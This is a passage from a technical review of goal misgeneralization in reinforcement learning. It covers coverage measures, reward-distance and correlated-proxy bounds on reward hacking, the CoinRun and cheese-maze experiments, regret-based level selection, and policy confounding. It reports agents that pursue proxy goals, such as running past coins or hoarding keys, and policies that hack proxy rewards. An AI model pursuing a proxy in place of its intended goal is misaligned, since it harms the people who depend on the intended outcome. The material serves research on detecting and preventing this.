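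High coverage is sufficient for a high return under certain assumptions, but it isn't necessary. An agent whose inductive bias happens to favour the intended goal could learn it from a few states.

### An illustration with 100 cells

In an invented maze of 100 cells, two goals require different actions in only four cells. For simplicity, both goals give the same reward for every action in the other 96, so only actions in the four cells where they differ can reveal which goal the designer meant. A wide run visits 95 cells but none of those four. A narrow run visits 50 cells, including all four, and tries both of the relevant actions in each of the four. Each run divides its time evenly among the cells it visits.

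| Measure | Wide run | Narrow run |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of cells visited | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of occupancy (maximum 4.61) | 4.55 | 3.91 |
| Concentrability, if the missed cells are reachable | infinite | infinite |
| Coverability | same maze, same value | same maze, same value |
| Share of time in the four cells | 0 | 0.08 |

The wide run has higher state coverage and entropy than the other run, but it contains no evidence about which goal is right. Concentrability is infinite for both runs, so it can't be used to rank them. Coverability can't be used either, because it is a property of the maze and is therefore the same for both.

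State coverage is still an excellent way to find the critical cells when their locations have nothing to do with the agent's habits. If the 95 cells were chosen at random, the run would miss all four critical cells only about once in 780,000 attempts. A random selection of 50 cells would include all four about 6 percent of the time. State coverage is misleading when the agent systematically skips the places where the goals differ, as a mouse does if it always takes the direct route to the corner and never enters the passage with the lever.

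### Coverage relative to a pair of goals

The last row of the table suggests a measure that depends on two goals, G and G′:

K(G, G′) = Σ d(s)

The sum is over the states where G and G′ require different actions and the agent tried both during training. K is 0 for the wide run and 0.08 for the narrow one. If the agent in the narrow run had always taken the same action in three of the four cells, K would fall to 0.02.

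If d includes how often each level appears, K reflects both environment coverage and state coverage. If one training maze in a hundred has the cheese away from the corner, and the goals agree in all the others, K can't exceed 0.01 however thoroughly the mouse explores. K can be much lower if the mouse never leaves its usual route in the mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

Two refinements make K more realistic. First, an action should count as tried only if the agent followed it far enough to reach a reward that would separate the goals. Suppose that at a fork a cheese-seeker would turn left and a corner-seeker right, and the cheese is ten steps down the left path. A mouse that turns left and gives up after three steps has tried the action but hasn't received that reward. Second, K should give less weight to actions the agent rarely tried, because a single try may have no lasting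 effect on a network. This can be done by replacing d(s) with the smaller of d(s,a) and d(s,a′), the occupancies of the two competing actions. In the narrow run, this sum is 0.04 if the agent splits its tries evenly, but 0.004 if it takes one of the actions only once in twenty visits.

K is a construction from the example and not an established predictor, but it has a close precedent in research on comparing policies. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data an experimenter needs to find the best policy in a given set. Part of the cost depends on

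Σ (d_1(s,a) − d_2(s,a))² / μ(s,a)

where d_1 and d_2 are the occupancies of two policies and μ is the distribution of the exploration data. Pairs that both policies visit equally often contribute nothing, so exploring them is a waste. Pairs that the policies visit differently make the sum large if the data rarely include them, and infinite if the data never do.

In their example, two policies differ only in states that the agent reaches with a probability of at most 3ε. Measuring each policy separately gives a corresponding sum of at least 1, but measuring only the difference reduces it to at most 15ε², or 0.0015 for ε = 0.01. Narang and colleagues also proved that measuring the differences isn't quite enough, because the experimenter also has to learn how often each policy would reach the states in question. A large difference in a state that hardly ever occurs may matter less than a small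 one in a common state. In the example, learning these frequencies takes at least about 210 episodes for ε = 0.01 and a 5 percent chance of error. To do this, their algorithm learns in detail how one reference policy behaves, then estimates how the others deviate from it. K has the same limitation, since it doesn't include how often deployment will lead to the states where two goals disagree.

### Comparing two named rewards

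The disagreement can also be measured between the reward functions themselves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC. It first removes harmless differences due to potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen coverage distribution of transitions and converts it into

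D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical goals have a distance of 0 and opposite goals have a distance of 1. In one of their examples, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so its behavior reveals no error until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 for the user and 2, 0 and 1 for the agent, and the coverage distribution weights the three states equally, the distance is 0.5.

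Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance D between two rewards limits how much return one reward's optimal policy can lose under the other. The bound is proportional to K_EPIC · D / (1 − γ), where K_EPIC (their K) is the largest ratio of how often either optimal policy makes a transition to how often the coverage distribution includes it. K_EPIC is therefore a form of concentrability restricted to the two optimal policies. The bound is loose, since its numerical factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600 for γ = 0.99. *STARC* (2023) argues that it also bounds the wrong quantity, because a designer needs to know how much return is at risk relative to the total available, and EPIC does not guarantee a limit on that.

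Both K and EPIC require somebody to name the candidate proxy first. This is easy in an experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, wrote down a proxy reward for each of their environments and used it only for evaluation. Agents that earned little intended return in distinguishing levels still earned proxy return there, which indicated that they were pursuing the proxy and weren't merely incompetent. In a realistic environment, the number of possible proxies is enormous, and the agent may learn one that nobody thought of. A high K for cheese against corner doesn't imply a high K for cheese against "the nearest yellow object". Wide general coverage therefore still has some value as protection against proxies nobody has named, even though a targeted run provides more evidence about any particular pair.

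### The correlated-proxy bound

The closest existing theory relating coverage to the damage from a wrong goal concerns reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, the proxy reward R̃ that the designer wrote has a correlation of r with the true reward R under the base policy. If a new policy π visits only pairs that the base policy also visits, then

ΔR / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔR̃ / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

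ΔR and ΔR̃ are the gains of π over the base policy in true and proxy reward, and σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new policy's occupancy departs from the base policy's:

χ² = Σ d_π(s,a)² / d_base(s,a) − 1

Suppose r is 0.8 and π improves the proxy reward by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1.5, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33 standard deviations. At χ² = 2.78 the guaranteed gain is zero, and at χ² = 9 the bound is −1.0, so π could lose up to one standard deviation of true reward. If π visits a pair that the base policy never visits, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

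The penalty is closely related to concentrability. Adding 1 to χ² gives the average of d_π/d_base over the places π visits, whereas concentrability takes the maximum of such ratios. Suppose π spends 10 percent of its time in a region where the base policy spends 0.1 percent, and matches the base policy's proportions within the region and outside it. The maximum ratio is 100 and the average is about 10.8, so χ² is about 9.8. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses an average of this kind as an objective for exploration, with a small extra term that discounts states hardly any policy reaches.

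Language-model training usually penalizes KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio and is only about 0.37 in this case. A KL penalty therefore penalizes rare but extreme departures much less than a chi-squared penalty does. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL also gives strictly weaker worst-case guarantees, although the difference is small when the policy can't move far from its reference.

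*Correlated Proxies* also argues that a penalty should apply to occupancy, not just to the choice of action in each state. In a diabetes treatment simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. To apply an occupancy penalty, the method estimates the ratio by training a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

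| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Staying near familiar states prevented the worst outcomes in all three simulators. It recovered most of the possible improvement in the glucose simulator but little in the pandemic one, where the penalized agent failed to find a much better policy. These results are also somewhat inflated, because the experimenters picked the best penalty strength for each environment using the true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

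In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the designer has written the intended reward and doesn't know the proxy. The inequality still applies because it compares two rewards under two distributions, whichever reward the agent trained on. For the mouse, take cheese as the true reward, the corner as the proxy, and the mouse's occupancies in training and deployment as the two distributions. If distinguishing mazes rise from 1 percent of levels to 90 percent, χ² is at least 0.9²/0.01 + 0.1²/0.99 − 1, or about 80. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the penalty inside the brackets is then about 1.26 standard deviations. If the mouse already reached the corner every time in training, its proxy reward can't increase to offset that penalty. A very high correlation during training therefore protects little against a large change in the levels.

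### Optimizing against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this account by considering every reward function that has correlation r with the known proxy. For each policy, they calculate the reward in this set that would make the policy look worst, then train the policy to do as well as possible against it. With both rewards scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and P denoting the new policy's average proxy reward, they prove that

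ΔR ≥ r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

This bound reaches zero at exactly the same point as the one in *Correlated Proxies*, and algebra shows that it is tighter everywhere else. For r = 0.8 and P = 1:

| χ² | Bound in *Correlated Proxies* | Bound in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

The improvement comes from subtracting P². The agent must depart somewhat from the reference policy to earn more proxy reward, and the new bound doesn't penalize that necessary departure.

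A designer worried about goal misgeneralization could in principle use this approach to consider every proxy with correlation r to the intended reward, without naming any of them. The designer would need only the value of r, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it. They tried several values in each environment and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. A variant of their method considers only proxies that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commute time. This makes the worst-case reward easy to interpret, but the variant's advantage declined when the true reward included features that the designer had left out.

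In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the new policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier occupancy penalty, while remaining competitive on true reward. The worst-case comparison leaves out trajectories that enter state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there and the worst case is unlimited. Liu and colleagues instead report how much time each policy spends in those pairs. They found that policies trained with the earlier penalty still visited them, because the discriminator had received too little training to recognize unfamiliar pairs. Training it more thoroughly reduced these visits considerably.

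Coverage remains difficult to estimate even with more training. Liu and colleagues' error bound for the occupancy ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so once sampling error dominates, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator found no unvisited pairs for any policy, but they caution that it may have failed to detect rare events.

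## Experiments that vary how often training separates the goals

Researchers can test how coverage affects goals more directly by training several agents in environments that differ only in how often the goals require different behavior, then checking which goal each agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind. A year before their paper came out, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) described early results in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. The agents played modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generates a new layout for every level. They learned from screen images with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy method.

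### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives its only reward, of 10. Langosco and colleagues put the coin against the wall at the right end of all 100,000 training levels, then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

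They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000, made the agents miss the coin much less often, and higher percentages helped further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read its graph as showing that goal failures fell to about a third.

The same commenter noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, and suggested that the agents had learned that running right wasn't enough before they were competent at anything harder. An agent that dies on the way can't run past the coin, so part of the drop in goal failures could reflect lost skill. The later paper measured deaths separately, on the training levels. It also added a baseline for how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than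 this baseline implies, so the coin had some influence on their behavior.

PPO trains two components together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. In CoinRun, both use the same layers to process the image. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases, even though the critic's estimate peaked at the wall. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped there.

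The critic learned to value the wall and the actor learned to move right, although both trained on the same levels. Coverage was consistent with at least three goals (the coin, the wall and the right-hand side), and something other than coverage determined which one each component learned.

### Cheese near the corner and spare keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

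This is surprising if "go to the corner" is the only proxy. Suppose the region is a square with four cells on each side. Ignoring walls, the cheese is in the exact corner in only one maze in 16, so a mouse that waits there misses it in about 94 percent of the training mazes. But a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around finds the cheese in every training maze, so for that proxy the share of distinguishing levels is still zero.

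In the third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. It earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. Unlike the corner, keys were an imperfect proxy even in training, because collecting them without opening chests earned nothing.

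### Three grid worlds with a controlled mix

The CoinRun experiment didn't test shares between zero and 2 percent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered that range with their own versions of these tasks, in 13-by-13 mazes. They wrote one generator that produces almost only distinguishing levels and another that produces almost only non-distinguishing ones, then mixed levels from the two. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

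| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Test levels | Share at which ordinary training became robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

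"Ordinary training" here means domain randomization, which draws a new batch of levels from the fixed mix for every round of PPO. Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and they scored well on the proxy in distinguishing levels. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy reward is hard to write down, Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys an agent carried. A level with three chests never requires more than three keys, so carrying more indicates hoarding.

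Agents could follow the proxy even after meeting many counterexamples. Each training round used 256 mazes for 128 steps, so 200 million steps amount to about 1.56 million mazes. At a share of 1 percent, about 15,600 of these had the cheese away from the corner, or slightly fewer because chance sometimes put it back there. That was not enough to stop the agent from following the proxy in Cheese in the Corner, probably because these mazes had too little weight in the updates. At a share of 0.001 percent, the agent would have met only about 16 such mazes, and their rarity alone could explain the result.

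Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1 percent, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first of the two earlier theorems, in which a smaller training tolerance rules out proxy policies at lower shares. At even lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still gave worse results than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

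The threshold also depends on how the agent perceives the level. The mouse receives each maze as a stack of grids, with one grid for the walls, one for its own position and one for the cheese. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position in six grids to make the dish easier to learn about than the cheese. With a single grid for the dish, even ordinary training was somewhat robust when only a small share of levels separated the goals, and adding grids made it much more prone to misgeneralize. The mix of levels was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the inductive bias created by the extra grids, and neither 1 percent nor 10 percent should be treated as a general requirement.

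The same caution applies to the 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun. Those agents learned from colour images at ten times the mice's learning rate. An agent running right in CoinRun also passes close to many randomly placed coins, so it can discover the reward through small deviations from its path, whereas the cheese in a maze may be far from the route to the corner.

Within each world, though, there is strong evidence that environment coverage caused the change in the learned goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the share themselves, kept the network, algorithm and amount of training the same, and repeated each run with three to eight random seeds. The finding may not extend beyond small worlds built around a known proxy. They also did not vary the agent's own exploration. PPO includes a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, and its size was fixed within each world, so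 the results don't show whether a more exploratory mouse would have needed fewer distinguishing mazes.

### How regret-based training finds rare levels

If a designer can't raise the share of distinguishing levels, perhaps because nobody knows which ones they are, the training method can search for them. The second theorem is a reason to look for levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that do this. Both keep a buffer of levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible performance.

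The simpler method is a version of prioritized level replay (PLR) from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. It repeats the following steps:

1. Choose at random whether to search for new levels or replay stored ones. In the mouse experiments, about one round in three was a replay.
2. In a search round, draw new levels from the training mix, run the current policy on them and estimate its regret on each. Put the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer, but don't train on any of them.
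3. In a replay round, draw levels from the buffer, train on them and update their regret estimates.

Suppose a corner-seeking mouse encounters a maze with the cheese elsewhere. If the maze's estimated regret is high, the maze goes into the buffer, and the mouse may train on it many times. Once the mouse reliably fetches the cheese there, the estimate falls and another maze replaces this one. A maze that makes up a tiny part of the training mix can therefore account for a large part of the actual training.

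The rule for choosing among stored levels comes from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020):

P_replay = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score favours levels with high scores, and P_stale favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1, so the score dominates.

The original method also trained on experience from the search rounds, but Jiang and colleagues showed that this can do harm. If a fraction p of training uses levels that maximize regret and the rest uses random levels, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the lowest achievable value by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1 and p = 1/3, that is 1.33, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. Training only on the replayed levels makes p equal to 1 and removes the gap. In the mouse's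 case, the random levels would mostly have the cheese in the corner, so training on them would dilute the signal from the rare levels where it is elsewhere.

PLR can only replay levels that the training mix has already produced. With two search rounds for every replay round, it would evaluate roughly 3.1 million mazes in a run of 200 million training steps. If distinguishing mazes made up a share of 0.00001 of the mix, PLR would encounter about 31 of them, and its buffer holds 4,096 levels.

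ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds a step to get around this limit. After each replay round, it makes small random changes to the levels the agent has just played, estimates the regret of the new versions and keeps the best ones. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so changing one useful level should produce many more. In the mouse experiments, ACCEL made 12 changes at a time, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main version, none of the changes moved the cheese, so they could produce many mazes with the cheese away from the corner, but only from a maze that already had it there.

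### How far the threshold moved

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method was robust at a share of 1 percent, and some were robust at much lower shares, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with access to the exact regret did best and was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, including 0.00001. At that share, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing mazes from the mix, so nearly all of its useful training levels must have been replays or edited copies.

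Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded how often each method trained on distinguishing levels. In almost every case, this was more often than the levels occurred in the mix, which is the mechanism the theory predicts. The regret-based runs took about twice as long because of the search rounds, but the extended runs in Cheese on a Dish suggest that ordinary training would not have closed the gap with the same extra time.

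Success depended partly on where the cheese was in the maze. One test kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Better training methods and higher shares of distinguishing mazes made the mouse succeed in more positions, but some agents still failed in some of them. In another test, the distinguishing mazes used in training had the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. The earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues also restricted the cheese this way, but here such mazes were only a fraction of the training mix. Ordinary training did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods replayed these mazes more often, but this was only sometimes enough to make the mouse fetch cheese from anywhere in the maze.

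When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR and the main version of ACCEL both failed, because neither had any such levels to store and ACCEL's edits couldn't create one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed one edit in each sequence to move the cheese to a random square. With this change, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing mazes and prevented misgeneralization. This is consistent with the limit on what exploration can do when no training level separates the goals, because the editor made such levels available. It also shows that a designer doesn't need to know the proxy as long as the editor varies the feature on which the goals differ, although someone still has to think of making the cheese movable.

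In another version of ACCEL, the last edit to each maze reset its type, so that the maze was distinguishing only with probability α. This version was less robust than the one that preserved the type, which suggests that much of ACCEL's advantage came from copying the rare distinguishing mazes it had found.

Looking for difficult levels isn't enough. When the same methods looked for levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, unsolvable mazes with the cheese walled off made up about 80 percent of the buffer in most runs of Cheese in the Corner, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary training mazes. The agents performed badly even with the cheese in the corner, probably because they so rarely received any reward.

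### When the agent has never done well in a level

The strongest results relied on calculating regret exactly. In the cheese worlds, a shortest-path algorithm can calculate the best possible return in each level. For Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a program that compares 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. A designer who had a program like this for a realistic task would have little need for reinforcement learning.

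They therefore also tested the kind of estimate described earlier, which subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from its highest return there so far. This works only if the agent has done well in the level at least once. That is likely in the cheese worlds, because the maze is small and an untrained mouse wandering at random will sometimes run into the cheese. If the mouse gets a return of 0.95 from a single early success and later ignores the cheese, the estimate is 0.95 for as long as the maze stays in the buffer.

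The requirement is much harder to meet in Keys and Chests. Ignoring discounting, suppose a mouse in a level with ten keys and three chests always spends most of the episode collecting keys and opens one chest. Its best and average returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although it could have earned 3. In a level with three keys and ten chests, suppose it averages 2.5 and has once earned the maximum of 3. Its estimated regret there is 0.5, so the method prioritizes this level, even though training on it does little to discourage hoarding keys.

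This appears to be what happened. With the estimate, neither method trained on distinguishing levels disproportionately often in Keys and Chests, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests in the distinguishing levels, which made agents unlikely to get a high return by luck. PLR suffered less than ACCEL, whose level editing became a disadvantage because it made more copies of levels that the estimate had wrongly favoured.

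The comparison between exact and estimated regret is the closest these experiments come to testing state coverage. The agent, the levels and the editing method were the same, and the only difference was whether the method was given a level's best return or relied on the agent to find it. ACCEL's failure with the estimate therefore shows how poor state coverage can undermine environment coverage in practice. More exploration within levels might have fixed this, but none of these experiments varied it.

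Regret estimates can be poor in other environments too. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the estimates that PLR and ACCEL commonly use, in a simulated robot that navigates by laser range sensor. They scored 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. One standard estimate, which compares the best return so far with the critic's predictions, rose slightly with the robot's success rate, so training often returned to levels the robot had already mastered. True regret worked well in simpler settings where they could calculate it. These experiments measured success at a single task, with no competing goals.

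Estimates that rely on the critic may be especially risky when a proxy exists. In CoinRun, the critic assigned a high value to the end of the level regardless of the coin. Suppose a mouse's critic similarly predicts a return of 0.9 on the way to an empty corner, in a maze where the mouse has never found the cheese. The mouse's best return is 0, and subtracting the prediction gives −0.9, so the maze that most needs replaying gets the lowest score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' estimate avoids this error by using the returns the agent actually received.

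Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time, and in their tests, selecting by it produced more reliable agents than PLR or ACCEL did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested this method against goal misgeneralization. Its obvious weakness there is that levels the agent rarely solves score low. If a mouse fetches the cheese in 2 percent of its attempts at a maze, the maze's learnability is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a maze it solves half the time. If it never fetches the cheese, the learnability is zero.

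Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best possible return, as Dennis and colleagues did with their second agent. This would help if the second agent explored differently enough to find the cheese. If it had the same network and bias towards the corner as the first, both agents would earn nothing in the maze, and the estimated regret would again be zero.

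## Experiments on how a settled policy narrows its own experience

The coin and cheese experiments varied which levels the agent trained on. An agent's experience can also narrow while the levels stay the same, because an agent that has settled on one route stops experiencing the others. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) studied a consequence they named policy confounding, in which the agent's own habits create a misleading correlation between what it observes and what earns reward.

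### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze with two goal cells at the right-hand end, one green and one purple, one at the top and one at the bottom. The agent starts on the left, where it sees a green or purple signal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal of the same colour and −1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 per step. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent's input includes its recent observations, so the information remains available later.

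An agent that wanders around the maze needs the signal, because it could be in the top row after either one. Once it always takes the top route after green and the bottom route after purple, its location shows which signal it saw. From the second step onward, it can ignore the signal without losing reward, as long as the routes don't overlap.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and tested them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slide from the top row to the bottom row or the other way. The agents' return dropped because they could no longer pick the correct goal. The ice only forces the agent onto routes that were possible in the original maze, where an agent could start along the top and cross over. The agent's policy creates the correlation between row and signal in the T-Maze, whereas in CoinRun the designers created the correlation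 between the coin and the end of the level.

### When partial information is enough

In the theory, a state representation is the part of the available information that a network uses. A representation is Markov if it is enough to predict the reward and the next situation for every state and action. In the T-Maze, the smallest such representation consists of the signal and the current location. A representation is π-Markov if it is enough to make these predictions for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Under the settled policy, location alone meets this weaker requirement after the first step.

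To show what goes wrong elsewhere, Suau and colleagues compare two rewards for arriving at the green goal:

R^π(green goal) = 1

R^π(do(green goal)) = 1 or −1

In the first line, the agent arrives by following its policy, so the signal must have been green. The "do" in the second line, a notation from causal inference, means placing the agent at the green goal regardless of how it would normally get there, so the signal could have been either colour. A representation is confounded when two such quantities differ. Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a policy makes it possible to drop information that the full task requires.

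A confounded representation can also include irrelevant information. If an agent always follows the same route through a fixed maze, the number of steps it has taken determines its location, so it could choose actions by step count and ignore where it is. Suau and colleagues point to earlier studies in which game-playing agents relied on timers or background clouds in this way.

These proofs establish that a shortcut exists, but not that an agent will take it. An agent that stores a separate value for every state would be safe, since its values for states it no longer visits wouldn't change. In a neural network, however, an update for a familiar state can change the output for an unfamiliar one.

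### Replay buffers and random actions

Suau and colleagues tested PPO and DQN in three grid worlds, with 10 random seeds each. PPO is on-policy, while DQN is off-policy and trains on samples from a replay buffer of stored experience.

| World | Task | What a settled agent can ignore | How the test disrupts the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Reach the goal that matches the signal | The signal, after the first step | Ice moves the agent to the other row |
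| Key2Door | Fetch a key, then open a door at the end of a corridor | Whether it already has the key | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Walk along the top row to a goal | Which of the two rows it is in | A sign forces it into the bottom row |

In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step, so policy confounding doesn't require hidden information. In all three worlds, PPO did well in training but failed in the test version. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences kept doing well in both long after its policy had converged. When the buffer held only 10,000 experiences, DQN's test performance in the T-Maze also declined.

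In the main DQN runs, the rate of random actions fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues set the final rate to 0.1 instead, DQN handled the icy maze even with the small buffer. PPO has no setting that fixes the rate of random actions, so they replaced 20 percent of its actions with random ones. Its test performance then stopped declining. Both changes also helped in Diversion.

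Neither was enough in Key2Door. Figures from a later version of that world, described below, suggest why. The agent starts four steps from the cell where the test begins, and the key is in the opposite direction. The agent has two actions, so overriding 20 percent of its moves at random makes it move away from the key about 10 percent of the time. To reach the test cell directly without the key, it would have to do this four times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 10,000. In the T-Maze, a couple of stray moves can take the agent from one row to the other, so the same amount of randomness gives useful coverage there but almost none in Key2Door.

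### Learning the signal and then ignoring it

PPO's performance in the test worlds rose with its training performance at first, and fell only after the agent had settled on a route, so a lack of early exploration can't explain the failure.

In a second T-Maze experiment, Suau and colleagues gave the policy network the same recent observations twice, changing only the colour of the signal, and measured how much its action probabilities differed. Before training, the colour made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right of the maze, where the agent chooses between the goals. The effect there was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, while the effect at the starting cell kept growing. The agent had first learned to check the signal when choosing a goal, then shifted that decision to its first move.

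In terms of the four conditions, the distinguishing situations were reachable and the agent had visited them, but they no longer had any weight in the updates. A measure of coverage over the whole run would not show this. At step 30,000 of a DQN run, the small buffer contains only experience from after the random actions stopped, while the large buffer still contains everything. But both agents acted almost at random in a tiny maze for thousands of steps, so both would have visited a high fraction of the states. The measure K has the same weakness if it uses occupancy over the whole run. A useful predictor would have to measure coverage in the data used in the late updates, or at least give that data more weight.

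This also suggests that a large buffer may only postpone the problem, because if random actions have stopped, even a buffer of 100,000 eventually fills with the settled policy's own experience. Suau and colleagues propose research into better rules for which experiences to keep.

Other work has found similar narrowing outside these grid worlds, although it measured performance and not goals. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment. It found that the model predicted rewards least accurately for action sequences that the current policy rarely takes. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic. Each model saved during training was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training, even though MuZero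 replays older experience.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested agents controlling simulated robots by starting each one partway through another agent's successful run. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed in 3.9 percent of ordinary tests, but in 81.6 percent of tests that started from another PPO agent's run. For SAC, an off-policy method that also rewards randomness in its actions, the rate rose from 0.9 to 38 percent. Replay and exploration may have helped, but each agent had still settled into its own posture and often couldn't recover from another agent's. Suau and colleagues see this as another case of policy confounding. The problem hardly appeared in a four-legged robot that is hard to tip over, where PPO failed in only about 3.5 percent of handovers between PPO agents.

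Lan and colleagues reduced the humanoid SAC failure rate to about 6 percent by restarting agents in states from their own earlier training. They chose states that the agent had once handled well but now rated poorly. Picking among the stored states at random gave a failure rate of about 20 percent. Neither change required more training steps, which supports the idea that the timing and choice of experience matter as well as the total amount.

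This kind of forgetting may not show up in ordinary training statistics. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a language-model agent that learned to fix software bugs while some of its tasks were gradually retired from training. Between steps 350 and 500, its average reward on retired tasks fell by about 0.1, and the share it solved in all four attempts fell from about 87 to 70 percent. The training score didn't reflect this loss because it covered only the remaining tasks. This counts as a narrowing of environment coverage because the training process removed the tasks. Part of the loss came from badly formatted or unfinished answers.

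### The role of the advantage function

The 2023 experiments suggested that PPO failed because it trains only on current experience. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that a common implementation detail is also responsible.

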